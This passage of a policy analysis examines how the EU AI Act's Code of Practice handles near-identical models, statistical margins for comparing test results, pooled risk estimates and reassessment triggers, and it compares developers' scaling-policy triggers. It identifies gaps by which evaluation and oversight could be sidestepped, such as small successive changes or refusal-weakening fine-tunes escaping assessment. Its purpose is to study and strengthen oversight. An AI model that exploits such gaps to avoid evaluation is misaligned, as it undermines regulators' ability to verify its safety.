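The rule thus accepts similarity to an earlier model in place of independent evidence, but still requires the developer's own evidence about the new model. This has a practical advantage, because repeating every outside test on near-identical models would take evaluators away from models that differ more. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 working days appropriate for most evaluations, and a large developer may release two models within ten days. However, the exemption also removes the public summary, so outsiders may be unable to check whether two models are near-identical.

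*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the rule as "pretty broad ranging". Its example is a developer that trains Claude's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together, shows that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to Sonnet. Inferring that Sonnet is also safe is fairly well justified for capabilities if Sonnet is the weaker model, since it should be less able to help with a difficult attack. The inference is weaker for failure rates, because a less capable model may also be easier to talk out of a refusal.

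If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the duties it skipped, which is a long time for a model in public use. The rule's appendix is also unclear about whether a model that used the exemptions can become the reference for the next one. If it can, safety could decline in small steps, as with medical devices.

#### How large a difference is negligible

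The Code does not specify the size of the "negligible margin of error", which heavily affects the result. Suppose two equally capable models each have a true accuracy of 50% on five benchmarks of 400 questions, and their results are independent. With no margin, the new model would score no higher than the old one on all five only about 4% of the time. A margin of 7 points, or two standard errors, would raise this to about 90%. But with that margin, a new model that was truly 5 points more accurate on every benchmark would also pass about 20% of the time.

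Developers must also allow for measurement error with "a sufficiently wide safety margin". This presumably works in the opposite direction, requiring scores somewhat below the reference model's. To satisfy both requirements, a developer would have to run larger tests or give both models the same questions and compare the results question by question.

The same difficulty arises with failure counts for the sixth release. Suppose the assessor accepts it if its observed failure rate in 50 prompts is no higher than the fifth release's, which was 6 in 400, or 1.5%. One failure in 50 would be 2%, so the sixth release could have none. It would be rejected 53% of the time if its true rate were also 1.5%, and would still pass 22% of the time if its true rate were 3%.

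#### Room for pooled estimates

The Code neither requires nor rules out pooling. A developer may express its estimate of a risk as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, so it could include a pooled estimate. The developer must also report all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks and compare scores across versions and test settings, so the AI Office could see the new version's results separately.

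When a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable, it has to leave a safety margin for uncertainties, and the Code's examples include the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". Back-tests can measure that accuracy. A developer whose predictions for its last five releases were poor would have a reason to use a wider margin for the sixth.

The AI Office also receives at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and it can ask for more. These samples help show how a test works, but five are too few to estimate the failure rate well. At a failure rate of 2.8%, there is an 87% chance that five samples contain no failure.

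#### Changes that require a new assessment

A developer must update its report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks has been materially undermined. The Code's examples of changes that can do this are further training, new tools and more computing power at the time of use. A material change in how people use the model can also count. A developer that changes the model deliberately must finish the new assessment before making the changed version available.

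In a new assessment, the developer need not repeat earlier parts that are "still appropriate", and it judges which parts qualify. This way of borrowing old evidence is separate from the rule on similar models. A developer that fine-tunes a model for billing questions might reasonably reuse the earlier analysis of who would want to misuse the model, but not the earlier model's refusal rate.

Evidence of danger carries over more easily than evidence of safety. A serious incident or near miss involving a similar model is an example of grounds for an update, even if the developer's own model has had no such incident. This asymmetry is sensible for safety, but ordinary pooling lacks it because it applies the same rule to good and bad results from an earlier release.

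### Enforcement in late 2026

The Code is voluntary, but the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, accept it as an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter. A developer that has not signed must show compliance in another way.

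The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to models for its own evaluations, require corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

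The Office could therefore test a claim of similarity itself, but it still depends largely on what developers tell it. In an open letter reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), three civil society groups argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify evaluation results. Martino Lena (2026) adds in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that developers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, without having to disclose these as decisions. Choosing the prior and which earlier versions to include in a pooled analysis would be decisions of the same kind.

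Comparing results between developers is even harder. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological risks. They also pay less consistent attention to settings other than standard release, such as programmes that give trusted users wider access. An assessor would struggle to pool such results across companies and would have little earlier data for judging a trusted-access version.

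### Developers' own triggers for testing

The large developers also set their own rules for when a new version needs a full assessment of severe risks. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit organisation that compares companies' safety practices, lists the frameworks in use in November 2025. They included version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, version 2 of OpenAI's and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's. All three relied heavily on increases in capability:

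- **Anthropic** required a comprehensive assessment if a model was "notably more capable" than earlier models that had been through one. This meant a fourfold increase in effective compute, which combines computing power with better algorithms, or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements.
- **OpenAI** covered every new frontier model it planned to release. An existing model needed a new assessment if a significant change in deployment, such as allowing customers to fine-tune it, made the old report no longer reasonably applicable. Minor updates needed one if they brought an unexpectedly large gain in capability.
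- **Google DeepMind** assessed a new frontier model before its first external release, and later versions if they had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better.

An equivalence rule can let a long chain of small changes escape assessment. Anthropic's comparison with fully assessed models prevented this. But a capability trigger can miss a fine-tune that weakens refusals without making the model more capable. OpenAI's rule on deployment changes covers some of these cases. The frameworks concern severe risks, and developers usually test refusals separately for each major release, so a model that does not set off a trigger may still have been tested.

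Anthropic has since revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* several times. Version 3.0 (February 2026) has a large section on Risk Reports, covering their scope, timing and external review. Anthropic lists version 3.3 as effective May 26, 2026.

Anthropic applied such a trigger when it released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025. In an addendum to the system card for Claude Opus 4, the company argued that the new model was not "notably more capable" than Opus 4 and so did not need a comprehensive assessment. It kept the same level of safeguards and still ran a smaller set of tests. Anthropic thus used the earlier assessment to decide how much new testing to do. The addendum compares the two models' results side by side without pooling them statistically, so readers can see the new model's own scores.
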